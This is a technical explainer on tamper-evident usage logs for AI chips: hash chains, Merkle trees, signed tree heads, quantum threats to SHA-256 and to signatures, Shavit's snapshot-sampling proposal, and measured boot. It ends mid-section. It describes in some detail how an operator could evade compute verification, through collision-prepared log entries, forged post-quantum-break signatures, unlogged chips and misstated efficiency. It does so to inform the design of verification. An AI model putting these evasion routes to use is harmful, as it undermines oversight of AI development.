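# Hash chains, Merkle logs and signed tree heads in AI compute usage records

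## Usage logs, hashes and signatures, and what a quantum computer does to each

A usage log is a sequence of entries recording what an AI chip or a cluster of chips computed, and when. The company that runs the chips keeps the log so that someone else can check it later. An entry for one chip and one hour could look like this, with invented values:

```
chip:              GPU-0417
time:              3 November 2026, 14:00 to 15:00 UTC
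hash of weights:   9f2c 07d1 ... 44e1
operations:        1.4 x 10^18
```

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A file of them can be hundreds of gigabytes, so the entry holds only a hash of it, a short fingerprint that anyone with the file can recompute. The operation count is roughly what an Nvidia H100 chip performs in an hour at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

Several people might want to check such an entry. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for models whose training took more than 10^25 operations, so a regulator could add up the entries of one training run to see whether it passed that threshold, which would take about seven million entries. An inspector under a treaty could look for runs that the treaty forbids. A customer who rents the chips could check the bill or whether the provider ran the model the customer paid for.

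Anyone who checks a usage log does so after the event, using a record supplied by the party being checked. The operator could have changed an entry, shown the regulator one log and the customer another, or written the whole log long after the events it describes. Hashes and digital signatures help guard against this. Hashes fix the content and order of the entries. Signatures tie the log to its operator, and in most designs they also provide the evidence that everyone saw the same log and that it existed at a given time. Someone with a large quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use, but the hashes would remain largely secure. A log that people still need to trust in 2040 may therefore keep some of its guarantees and lose others, depending on its design.

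### Hashes, chains and trees

A hash function H turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length. The usual choice is SHA-256, a US federal standard with an output of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Cryptographers want three properties from it:

- Preimage resistance: given a hash y, nobody can feasibly find an input x with H(x) = y.
- Second-preimage resistance: given an input x, nobody can feasibly find a different input x′ with H(x′) = H(x).
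- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs x and x′ with H(x) = H(x′).

A second preimage and a collision both involve two different inputs with the same hash. A forger looking for a second preimage has to match the hash of an input x that somebody else fixed, while a forger looking for a collision picks both inputs and so needs far fewer attempts. Hitting one given 256-bit value with random inputs takes about 2^256 attempts. But 2^128 random inputs form about 2^255 pairs, and each pair agrees with probability 2^-256, so a matching pair is likely to turn up at around that point. This is the birthday bound, and it holds for every 256-bit hash, however well designed. Even 2^128 hashes would take Bitcoin's miners some ten billion years at their combined rate of very roughly 10^21 hashes a second.

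A hash chain applies H to the entries one after another. Write e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on for the entries and || for joining two strings end to end. Starting from a fixed value h₀, the chain is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

A log might have four entries, one for each hour of an afternoon. The last hash, h₄ = H(h₃ || e₄), is the head of the log and commits to every entry so far. If the operator changes the operation count in e₂, h₂ changes, and so do h₃ and h₄. Swapping two entries or dropping one also changes the head. A checker who wrote down h₄ at the time can later ask for the four entries, recompute the chain and compare the result with h₄.

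The drawback is the length of that check. To convince the checker that e₂ belongs under h₄, the operator has to hand over h₁, e₂ and every later entry. For four entries that is nothing, for a billion it is a nuisance, and it also reveals everything the chips did afterwards. A Merkle tree, a binary tree of hashes with a single root at the top, avoids this. With four entries it looks as follows:

- Leaves: L₁ = H(0 || e₁), L₂ = H(0 || e₂), L₃ = H(0 || e₃), L₄ = H(0 || e₄)
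- Middle: A = H(1 || L₁ || L₂), B = H(1 || L₃ || L₄)
- Root: R = H(1 || A || B)

The root R is the head of this log. The 0 and 1 at the front keep leaves and inner nodes apart, so that nobody can pass off the pair L₁ || L₂ as if it were an entry. Now suppose an inspector holds R and wants to see the third hour. The operator sends e₃ together with two hashes, L₄ and A. The inspector computes L₃ from e₃, then B from L₃ and L₄, then the root from A and B, and compares the result with R. Those two hashes are the inclusion proof. Its length grows with the number of levels in the tree, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. (A related proof shows that a later tree contains an earlier one unchanged.)

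The inspector in this example has learned nothing about e₁ and e₂, and has learned only the hash of e₄. That hash does not fully hide e₄, because preimage resistance protects only inputs that nobody can guess, and a log entry is rather guessable. The inspector knows the chip and the hour, could take the weights from a list of public models, and could try plausible operation counts. To keep neighbouring entries private, an operator has to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

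### What a cheat has to find

None of this stops an operator who keeps every copy of the head. The operator can change e₂, recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄ in microseconds, and present a log that passes every check. Hashes expose the change only if someone else holds a copy of the original head, which all the cases below assume.

Suppose first that the log was honest when the operator handed over the head, and that the operator later wants to change an entry. To replace e₂ with a false e₂′ without changing the head, the operator needs a value that gives H(h₁ || e₂′) = h₂, which is a second preimage. Letting h₂ change and adjusting e₃ until the chain returns to the old h₃ poses the same problem. A log with a billion entries offers at most a billion targets at once, which could reduce the search from 2^256 to about 2^226 and makes no practical difference.

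An operator who plans to cheat from the beginning has an easier task, because they only need a collision. Before writing the entry, they look for a harmless version and a true version that share a hash. They log that hash and later produce whichever version they need. The search requires a part of the entry that can vary freely without looking odd, and the hash of the model's weights is such a part. Flipping the least significant bits of a few thousand weights leaves a model's behaviour practically unchanged. An operator could therefore generate variants of a permitted model and a forbidden one until they found one of each with the same hash, and the log entry would be correct for both.

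A very similar attack took place outside AI in 2008, when researchers used a collision in MD5, an older hash function, to prepare two certificates with the same hash. A commercial certificate authority signed the harmless one, and the researchers copied its signature to the other, which let them act as a certificate authority. Because they had prepared both certificates, they did not need to attack an existing one.

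Kelsey and Kohno showed in 2006 that a forger can also publish a head first and decide later, within limits, which history to place under it. The forger builds a large tree of collisions that all lead to the published value, then searches for filler that connects the chosen history to some branch of the tree. For a 256-bit hash built like SHA-256, this takes about 2^171 evaluations, more than finding a collision and far less than finding a preimage.

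Most uses of hashing depend on second-preimage resistance, because the party that creates the data has no wish to deceive anyone. A usage log depends on collision resistance, which is easier to break, because the party that keeps the log might want to falsify it.

### Quantum search against SHA-256

Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996, is the general quantum method for searching when there is no structure to exploit. The computer starts with an equal superposition of all N candidates. Each round flips the sign of the amplitude of the candidate that meets the condition, then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which increases the marked candidate's amplitude by about 2/√N. The chance of measuring a candidate is the square of its amplitude, and after about 0.8 × √N rounds a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer. For a preimage or a second preimage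 of SHA-256, N is 2^256, so the search takes about 2^128 rounds.

Halving the exponent still leaves the search impractical. The rounds must run one after another, and each runs all of SHA-256 on error-corrected quantum hardware. At a billion rounds a second, a generous assumption, 2^128 rounds would take about 10^22 years. Adding machines helps less than with ordinary computers, because splitting the candidates among p machines shortens the search only by a factor of the square root of p, so a million quantum computers would be a thousand times faster than one.

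Finding collisions requires a different algorithm from finding preimages, and the literature on logs sometimes confuses the two. TrustFabric, a team that builds open-source software for public logs, writes that Grover's algorithm speeds up the search for collisions quadratically and so reduces a 256-bit hash to 128 bits of security. That figure is correct for preimages. For collisions, the birthday bound already limits a 256-bit hash to 128 bits of security against ordinary computers.

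Brassard, Høyer and Tapp (1997) introduced the quantum algorithm for finding collisions. It first hashes about 2^85 inputs classically and stores the results in a table. It then uses Grover's search to find another input whose hash is in the table. About one input in 2^171 qualifies, so the search takes about 2^85 rounds, the square root of that number. This reduces the evaluations of H needed to find a collision from 2^128 to about 2^85. The loss of security is less serious than that reduction suggests, because the algorithm also needs a table of 2^85 cells, all of which the quantum computer must be able to read in superposition.

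Daniel Bernstein objected in *Cost analysis of hash collisions* (2009) that anyone who could afford such a table would do better to spend the money on ordinary processors. With a table of M cells, the quantum search takes about 2^128/√M rounds, while a classical collision search on M small ordinary processors in parallel takes about 2^128/M steps. The classical machine is therefore faster for every M. When M is 2^85, it needs about 2^43 steps, while the quantum machine needs about 2^85.

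The claim that quantum collision search doesn't beat classical search assumes that a cell of memory costs about as much as a small processor, which is disputable. In 2017, Chailloux, Naya-Plasencia and Schrottenloher found a quantum collision search that doesn't need quantum access to a large table. For a 256-bit hash, it takes about 2^102 steps on a small quantum computer with about 2^51 cells of ordinary memory. If ordinary memory is cheap enough compared with processors, their method beats the classical search. But 2^102 sequential quantum steps are about as unreachable as 2^128 classical ones, so a designer who wants SHA-256 to last has little reason to worry about quantum search, whichever way memory is priced.

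### Mathematical attacks on SHA-256

A cleverer attack than brute force would exploit the inner workings of SHA-256, which processes its input in 64-byte blocks and mixes each block into a running state over 64 steps. Cryptanalysts measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. The record for collisions stood at 31 steps from 2013 until 2026, when Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported attacks on up to 37 steps in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*. A separate team, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), also reached 37 steps in theory and made the attack practical at 35 steps, in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*. A few days later, some of the same cryptanalysts published *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which estimated that a 36-step collision would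 take 2^58.1 operations, which is within practical reach, and a 38-step collision 2^104.3.

The 39 in that title refers to SHA-512, a related function with a longer output than SHA-256. The paper gives an ordinary collision attack on 39 steps of SHA-512 with a complexity of 2^178, but Li and colleagues state that their method yields no effective attack on 39-step SHA-256. A 39-step attack on SHA-256 does exist and has been practical since 2024 at the latest, but it produces a semi-free-start collision, in which the forger also chooses the function's starting state. The standard fixes that state, so a log keeper cannot choose it. This is true even in a hash chain, where the previous hash, hᵢ₋₁, enters as part of the message and leaves the starting state unchanged. For ordinary collisions, which would let an operator prepare two versions of an entry, the figure to quote for SHA-256 is therefore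 38 of 64 steps, as of June 2026.

How safe a margin the remaining 26 steps provide is partly a matter of judgement. An advance of seven steps in one year, after more than a decade without any, is fast, and much of it seems to come from better automated search tools. But the computation required rises by a factor of about 2^46 between 36 and 38 steps, and the characteristic that the method relies on becomes too improbable at 39.

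Preimage attacks reach more steps of SHA-256 than collision attacks do, but they are less of a threat. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the first preimage attacks on 46 and 47 steps, up from 45. These results are theoretical, and are of interest because they beat exhaustive search. The paper also improves the preimage attack on the full MD5, whose history is more instructive for anyone who keeps logs. Researchers first produced MD5 collisions in 2004, and a laptop can now find one in seconds, but preimages are still out of practical reach. If SHA-256 collisions became practical too, an operator could from then on prepare pairs of entries with the same hash, but earlier honest entries would stay fixed under their old tree heads.

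AI systems have recently become another source of attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic published cryptanalysis by its model Claude Mythos, including an improved attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of the cipher AES-128. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) argues that this posed no threat to AES, and that the more significant finding was perhaps that the model had found nothing stronger. This is mildly reassuring for hash functions, which belong to the same symmetric branch of cryptography, though it concerns only one model and one cipher. In December three US federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but without "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The statement does not name the affected systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026), and nothing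 public suggests that SHA-256 is among them.

### Signatures, and how Shor's algorithm forges them

A checker who holds a head still has to know where it came from. The common solution is a signed tree head, in which the log's operator digitally signs the head together with the log's size and the time. The operator signs with a private key, and everyone else verifies the signature with the matching public key. Once the regulator holds a signed tree head, the operator can no longer claim that the log was somebody else's or that its contents were different at that time.

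Signatures also help against a split view, in which an operator shows different versions of one log to different people. Each version has sound hashes and a genuine signature, so a customer who sees only one can't detect the split. Many public logs therefore rely on witnesses, independent parties who check that the operator has only appended entries before they add their own signature, called a cosignature, to the log's head.

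Most of these are classical signatures, which use RSA or elliptic curves. Their security depends on arithmetic that is easy to do and hard to reverse. On an elliptic curve, the private key is a number d and the public key is the point Q = dG, where G is a standard public point and dG is the sum of d copies of G. Computing Q from d takes a fraction of a millisecond, but recovering d from Q takes an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps on the usual 256-bit curves.

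In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to go backwards efficiently. Fernandez (2026), in *Beyond LWE*, a survey of post-quantum assumptions, describes the result as undermining RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography alike. The idea is to turn the search for the key into a search for a repeating pattern. Consider the function

f(a, b) = aG + bQ

Because Q = dG, this equals (a + bd)G. If a goes down by d and b goes up by 1, f keeps its value. So f repeats in the direction (−d, 1), and anyone who learns that direction has the private key. A classical computer evaluates f one pair at a time and would have to find a repetition by chance. A quantum computer evaluates f on a superposition of all pairs (a, b), then applies the quantum Fourier transform, an operation that extracts the frequency of a repeating pattern. Measuring the result gives two numbers u and v with v = ud, in arithmetic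 modulo the order of G (the number of distinct multiples of G). Dividing v by u gives d.

For RSA, the pattern is in the powers of a number. For example, to factor 15, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7^2 = 49, and 49 − 1 = 48 shares the factor 3 with 15. For a 2,048-bit RSA key the period is extremely long, and finding it is the only step that needs a quantum computer. The private key can then be calculated from the factors with ordinary arithmetic.

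Nobody knows of a comparable repeating pattern that links SHA-256's inputs to its outputs, so quantum attackers have to use Grover's much slower search.

Shor's attack needs only the public key, which a log operator has to distribute for the log to be useful. It recovers the real private key, so a forged signature is mathematically as good as a genuine one. According to TrustFabric, an attacker could then sign a root over different entries in a public log, and clients would blame the log for misbehaving because they could not tell the forged head from the authentic one. If the attacker also forged cosignatures, a split view might go unnoticed.

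The operator who keeps a usage log may also welcome doubt about its signatures. The signature break is the point from which someone can forge signatures of a given kind. After it, an operator can claim that an incriminating signed tree head from 2027 is a forgery, and no mathematical test can settle the matter. A date before the break doesn't rule out forgery, because the signer chooses the time written in a tree head. Anyone who extracts the key in 2035 can sign a head dated 2027.

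### When the signature break might come

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures have fallen quickly. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than a million physical qubits, and in February 2026 the Pinnacle Architecture design lowered this to about 100,000. For Bitcoin's elliptic-curve signatures, an article on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports an estimate by the start-up Oratomic of 10,000 neutral-atom qubits, which might need a couple of hundred days to break one key. The article presents the three figures as successive tenfold reductions, but the first two are for RSA and the third is for elliptic-curve signatures, so the fall for either system alone is less steep than the article suggests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a paper of 23 November 2026 used AI-assisted optimisation to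 make the attack on RSA-2048 more efficient still.

These calculations are theoretical, and current quantum hardware is far from able to carry them out. In the press release *Project Eleven Awards 1 BTC Q-Day Prize for Largest Quantum Attack* (AAP), the company Project Eleven described a 15-bit elliptic-curve key as the largest anyone had recovered on a quantum computer by April 2026. Real keys have 256 bits, whereas a 15-bit key has only 32,767 possible values, which a laptop can try in an instant.

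An attack that took a couple of hundred days per key would be useless against many targets, such as a website that changes its key every few months. It would still work against a log, where one key may sign tree heads for years and the old heads stay valuable long after the operator has retired the key.

Governments and companies have set dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography without waiting for a quantum computer that can break current signatures. The replacement signatures are based on lattices (ML-DSA) or hashes (SLH-DSA, LMS, XMSS). The lattice kind drew new theoretical scrutiny in November 2026, but no practical attack. TrustFabric reports that Google, Cloudflare and the certificate authority Let's Encrypt all aim for 2029. MeriTalk reports that a White House budget office memo of June 2026 requires US federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key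 establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, and their remaining systems by 2035. National security systems have an earlier deadline of 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), which covers the National Security Agency's call in December to speed up.

The federal memo gives signatures a year more than key establishment, which makes sense for most purposes. Spies can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer, a practice that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". A signature that protects a login or a web connection is needed only for seconds, and forging it ten years later harms nobody. But a signature on a usage log, like an encrypted message, needs long-term protection. If a treaty inspector will want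 to rely on it in 2040, it must still be unforgeable then. An operator who keeps signing with elliptic curves until 2031 will have produced years of records that are still needed after their signatures can be forged.

### Five questions for every log

A log provides several guarantees that depend on different mechanisms, so whether it can still be trusted after a signature break is too broad a question. It helps to ask five separate questions about each design.

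1. **Is the content unaltered?** Hashes answer this, provided the checker holds a head from before the suspected change, or can get one from a source that the operator does not control. If the only evidence for the old head is a classical signature on it, the answer falls with the signature.
2. **Whose log is it?** This is the natural job of a signature. A hash is no help, because anyone can compute one. Without signatures the checker needs some other link to the operator, such as a copy that the operator delivered in person.
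3. **Did everyone see the same log?** Two people can compare heads directly, and if the heads match, the logs match. When they cannot meet, they depend on the cosignatures of witnesses, or on a published head, meaning one placed where many people keep copies, such as a newspaper or a blockchain.
4. **When did it exist?** A hash chain proves order: whoever computed h₃ already had h₂. It gives no dates. For those the log needs either somebody's signed statement of the time or a published head whose date others can confirm.
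5. **Is it complete?** Neither tool goes very far here. The checker can demand an entry for GPU-0417 for every hour of the year and will notice a missing afternoon. But an operator who never connected GPU-0418 to the logging system can produce a flawless log of everything else, and only evidence from outside the log, such as chip sales or the power bill of the building, would give that away.

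## A log of weight snapshots on AI chips: Shavit's 2023 proposal and its successors

Hashes protect a usage log only after it is written, so an operator who writes the log can make false entries from the start. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) therefore proposed that the chips keep the log themselves. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The proposal aims to give governments high confidence that nobody has used a large number of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules, while letting developers keep their models and data confidential. Software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the neural network's weights, and the developer keeps enough information about each training run to explain the snapshots. Inspectors use a directory of chip owners to choose a random sample of chips to examine.

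### What the chip records

The chip's firmware, the low-level code that controls it, periodically reads the weights in the chip's memory, hashes them and keeps the hash. Weights are useful to record because training changes them at every step, whereas a chip that only answers users' questions holds the same weights day after day. A developer is unlikely to reach the weights from halfway through a run without doing the first half of the training. In a large run, each chip holds only a slice of the model, so its snapshots cover only that slice.

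The hashes of one snapshot a day for five years take up less than 60 kilobytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The hashes also don't reveal the weights, since nobody can guess the half-trained weights of a private model.

If the operator can't predict when the firmware will take a snapshot, cheating with a hash collision becomes much harder, because the operator would have to prepare permitted weights with the same hash in advance for every intermediate state of the forbidden run.

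The hashes must then survive in a building the operator controls until an inspection. Shavit considers two ways of storing them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, describes storage options that it calls similar. In one, the chip keeps its records in secure storage, which only trusted software might be able to edit. In the other, the chip securely stores just a count of its records, for instance by burning tiny fuses that nobody can restore. The operator can then hold the records, and the inspector compares their number with the count. But a count doesn't stop the operator from replacing one record with another, so the chip also has to authenticate each record with a key. Records stored on the chip don't need this key if the inspector reads them directly.

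Shavit's proposal hashes each snapshot separately, so each hash commits to the content of one snapshot and to nothing before it. The hashes alone therefore don't reveal that one is missing. A hash chain would expose the deletion, provided that the operator could not tamper with the head of the chain.

### Matching a snapshot to a training run

A hash doesn't show an inspector how the weights were produced, so the developer keeps a transcript of every training run. The transcript contains the training data, settings, code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the transcript of the run that produced those weights.

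The inspector must then check whether the training in the transcript produces the weights on the chip. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit adapts proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The inspector picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps from the first checkpoint in each pair, and compares the result with the second. The check can run on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured, so that the weights and data never leave the developer's control.

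The inspector can't retrain up to the snapshot and compare hashes unless the developer has made the training exactly repeatable. Repeating a training run on different hardware usually gives slightly different weights, because the chips round and add numbers in a different order, and changing even one bit of the weights changes the hash completely. If the training isn't exactly repeatable, the developer must also keep the snapshot itself. The inspector hashes that copy to confirm that it is what the chip held, then checks that retraining comes close enough to it.

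Even a transcript that passes this test could be false. Baker and colleagues distinguish two requirements: the declared work must produce the declared result, and nobody should be able to make such a declaration without doing the work. Retraining tests the first. A developer could violate the second by joining parts of two runs, and a random selection of segments would probably miss the join. A low-compute test run on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights, is more likely to find it. A developer could also submit "training" code that merely copies finished weights out of the data file. Random initial weights and a randomly ordered training set, both of which the inspector can verify, block many such tricks, but Baker and colleagues describe the defences as heuristic and say that researchers have tested them only to a limited extent.

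The inspector can calculate the operation count from the model size and amount of data in the transcript, once retraining has shown the transcript to be plausible. In a log that the operator writes, the count is only the operator's claim. Hashes fix which weights and transcript the inspector is checking, and retraining provides the evidence that the run took place as described.

### How many chips to inspect

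Suppose that a forbidden run used a share f of the operator's chips and that an inspector examines n chips at random. Each chip has a probability of 1 − f of having had no part in the run, so the probability of catching it is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Shavit instead uses f for the number of snapshots a chip takes per day. If the run used 10 per cent of the chips, inspecting 44 chips gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used. If it used 1 per cent, the same chance requires inspecting 459. The total number of chips does not appear in the formula, so 459 inspections work about as well for a million chips as for 50,000.

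An operator can make f smaller by using fewer chips for longer. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 300,000 chip-days on H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed. An operator with 100,000 H100s could finish it in three days using all of them, in 90 days using about 3,300, or in a year using about 815. The inspector needs to check about 90 chips for a 95 per cent chance of catching the 90-day run, and about 370 for the same chance of catching the year-long run. A slower run is therefore harder to catch, but the operator has to wait a year for a model that competitors could train in a few weeks.

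For a one-year run with an inspection every 30 days, Shavit calculates 771 samples a year, or about 63 chips a visit. By the formula above, 771 samples give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that used only 0.3 per cent of the chips.

The formula assumes that every chip used in the forbidden run holds a snapshot from it. If a chip takes r snapshots a day at random times and works on the run for d days, the probability that it takes none during the run is e^(−rd). With one snapshot a day, that probability is 5 per cent after three days and practically zero after two weeks, so the operator gains very little by moving the run quickly from chip to chip.

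Missing chips are a more serious problem. Chips in large clusters break down regularly, so an operator who learned which ones the inspector had selected could report any that would reveal a violation as broken and scrapped. The rules would have to either require the operator to keep broken chips or count a missing chip as a failed inspection.

### Reading the log in person or over a network

An inspector who takes a chip out of its rack and reads its log through a cable knows where the log came from. The chip doesn't have to sign anything, so this step still works if the signature scheme is broken. But the inspector relies on custody. The chip must be the one listed in the directory, and nobody can have swapped or opened it. There is a precedent at nuclear sites, where, according to Baker and colleagues, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the logs of monitoring devices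 in person, under the supervision of the site's owner.

A log that arrives over a network has no such link to a chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how a signature can supply one. The chip generates a key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and the verifier receives the public key before any measurements begin. The chip then signs its measurements with the private key. To stop the operator from resending an old clean log, the verifier can send the chip a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip must sign along with the log.

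If that signature is classical, then once classical signatures can be forged, the operator could answer any nonce with a clean log for a chip that had spent the month on a forbidden run. The nonce would still prove that the answer was recent, but the verifier could no longer tell whether it came from the chip.

If an inspector collected a log over a network before the signature scheme was broken, and the inspectorate has stored it safely since, the inspectorate can still trust its own copy because it checked the signature before forgery was practical. It could not use that copy to convince another government, however, because by then anyone could have forged the signature.

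The scheme still relies on a signature even when inspectors collect logs in person. Shavit's log is only as reliable as the firmware that writes it, so the operator must not be able to replace the firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain the usual protection in *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part report on hardware guarantees. A chip with secure boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. If someone can forge that signature, the operator can install firmware that skips inconvenient snapshots, and an inspector will read a false log from a genuine chip. Snapshots that inspectors collected before forgery became possible are unaffected, but later ones are suspect.

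The manufacturer may be unable to fix this on chips it has already sold. Baker and colleagues point out that the code a chip runs first is often stored in read-only memory, which nobody can update electronically. If that code checks only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, it will do so until the chip is scrapped. An inspector who distrusts the firmware could have a laboratory take some of the chips apart layer by layer and scan the memory that stores it, which destroys those chips but doesn't require a signature.

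Sampling makes these physical methods practical. No inspectorate could visit a million chips a month, so a regime that required every chip's log every month would have to use networks and signatures. But a small team could visit a few hundred chips a year, so Shavit's scheme can do without chip signatures where most remote schemes depend on them, although it still needs the signature on the firmware.

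### Later proposals and the chips in use

The 2025 and 2026 proposals mostly move towards fuller records and remote checking. O'Gara and colleagues would put meters on the chip to measure clock cycles or other signs of activity, so that a regulator could add up the computation used to produce a model. Baker and colleagues describe workload certificates, which would cover all of a chip's activity instead of sampling it as snapshots do. The chip would sign a statement that it produced a particular model from particular code and data. The developer would declare which parts of memory held weights and which held data, and trusted software on the chips would test the declaration or sign a record for later testing.

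Petrie and Aarne prefer not to trust the AI chip. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, add a separate guarantee processor that observes the chip's work inside a tamper-evident enclosure. Because the processor is separate, its designers can publish the design for others to examine, and engineers could fit some versions to existing machines. New chips with the processor built in would displace older hardware at the frontier of AI development an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. The report nevertheless sets 2027 as the target for deployment, in time for the large data centres planned for the second half of the decade.

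That target now looks out of reach for built-in hardware. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 such mechanisms by maturity and placed on-chip metering under "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari also quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide enough deployment.

Chips designed on such a schedule will still be running in the 2030s, so the choice of signature scheme matters now. O'Gara and colleagues describe signed measurements but name no signature scheme, and Baker and colleagues name none in their outline of workload certificates. Petrie and Aarne include authenticated communication and a secure update process in their design goals without tying either to an algorithm. None of them specifies post-quantum protection, though a designer could meet all of these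 descriptions with ML-DSA or a hash-based signature.

Ansari reports one concrete choice of signature scheme, in an earlier design by Petrie for licensing chips. The design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks a licence with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature, using a public key stored in memory that the factory sets permanently. If classical signatures were broken, the chip's owner could forge licences for it, and no update could replace the key. ECDSA is attractive because it is compact. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and post-quantum signatures are much longer.

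Today's data-centre chips offer much less than this. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, state that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging, meaning a record that the machine's owner can't alter unnoticed. The H100 does count operations and memory accesses, but software with full privileges on the host computer can reset, forge or suppress those counters. This comes from the paper's introduction, not from an experiment. It agrees with Ansari's observation that the manufacturer designed the counters for debugging. An operator could therefore forge the H100's counts before hashing and signing them correctly, and the log would preserve the false numbers.

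A logger could run in the H100's Confidential Computing mode, which shields a workload from the host and can produce signed statements about the software in use. But Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who have broken the mode at low cost, and Nvidia doesn't design it to withstand advanced physical attacks. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count for 2024, which lists 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies for ordinary processors. For any log that relies on the chip's own security, an attack on the hardware is a more immediate danger than an attack with a quantum computer.

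### Computing that nobody logged

If two operators run the same permitted job on 8,000 chips each, and one also runs a forbidden job on 2,000 other chips with logging switched off, both can hand over identical logs. Any check of hashes or signatures is a calculation on the log, so it gives the same result for both operators. This is true for every hash function and signature scheme, with or without a quantum computer. To tell the two apart, an inspector needs evidence that the operator running the forbidden job could not leave out.

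Shavit's chip directory would let an authority ask for the logs of every AI chip. Only a handful of manufacturers make these chips, so the authority could follow each one from the factory to its owner and through every resale. O'Gara and colleagues add that the verifier should know which chips worked together in a cluster, because otherwise a developer could report only some of the chips in a run. The directory can't easily account for chips that companies sold before it started. Baker and colleagues propose using whistleblowers, interviews with staff, satellite images and intelligence agencies to find hidden data centres.

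Anyone who knows which chips an operator has can roughly check whether the log accounts for their use. If 10,000 chips ran for 30 days, it must account for 7.2 million chip-hours. A declared training run of 10^25 operations would need about 7.1 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed, which is nearly all of them. But if the operator had found a way to run at 50 per cent, the same training would have taken only 5.7 million, leaving about 1.4 million for a hidden run a quarter of the size of the declared one.

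If the inspector assumed 50 per cent efficiency from the start, an honest operator who managed only 40 per cent could not account for a fifth of the hours. Baker and colleagues propose estimating the efficiency achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping operators reach it. They note that training commonly achieves around 50 per cent already, although utilisation across all kinds of work ranges from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent.

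Power readings provide a check on the number of hours and, less reliably, on the operations. In principle, the number of operations between two times is

∫ P(t) × η(t) dt

where P is the power that the chips draw and η is the number of operations they perform per joule. The difficulty lies in η, which depends on the kind of work, the temperature, the cooling and the age of the chip. The same reading may be consistent with several workloads, and an operator can exploit the choice. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have done 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 of each but has really done 200 of each. An inspector can counter this by insisting on a declaration that makes efficient use of both servers. Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as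 climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false positive rate.

Network taps give more direct evidence of the computation. A tap is a device on the cables between servers that records a random sample of the traffic, including the instructions sent to the chips. The inspector can then compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced. Recording everything would fill a one-terabyte disk every 0.1 to 10 seconds per tap, so the tap has to sample or process the data on the spot. Taps between servers capture less than taps between individual chips would, but fitting taps between chips would be very difficult. Baker and colleagues also call it an unsolved problem to establish from such data that a cluster ran only the declared code.

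Monfared and colleagues instead treat both the chip and its host as untrusted. A challenger sends the chip a fresh puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication, and times the answer. A chip that is secretly busy with other work will answer more slowly. They found that timing and memory delays can reveal patterns of use, but present these measurements as heuristic indicators and do not claim that the method withstands every adversary. The puzzles also take computing time away from the chip's real work.

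Taps and meters also produce logs. These are stored in the operator's building, and the operator would sometimes want to change them. Sending the readings over a network would again require signatures that stay secure after the break. For power meters, Baker and colleagues suggest following the practice at nuclear sites, where inspectors read tamper-evident devices in person.

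## Measured boot: a hash chain whose head stays inside the chip

The hash chain that would expose a missing snapshot in Shavit's scheme needs a head that the operator can't alter. Most new servers already contain a chip that stores such a head, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This small security processor helps a computer record which software it started, a procedure called measured boot. The record doesn't show how much computing the machine did, but of the mechanisms already in wide use, it is the closest to an on-chip usage log.

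### The extend operation and the event log

A typical TPM has 24 registers for these records, each as long as one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend it, by sending the module a measurement m, which is the hash of a piece of code or data. The module then replaces the register's old value with a new one:

r_new = H(r_old || m)

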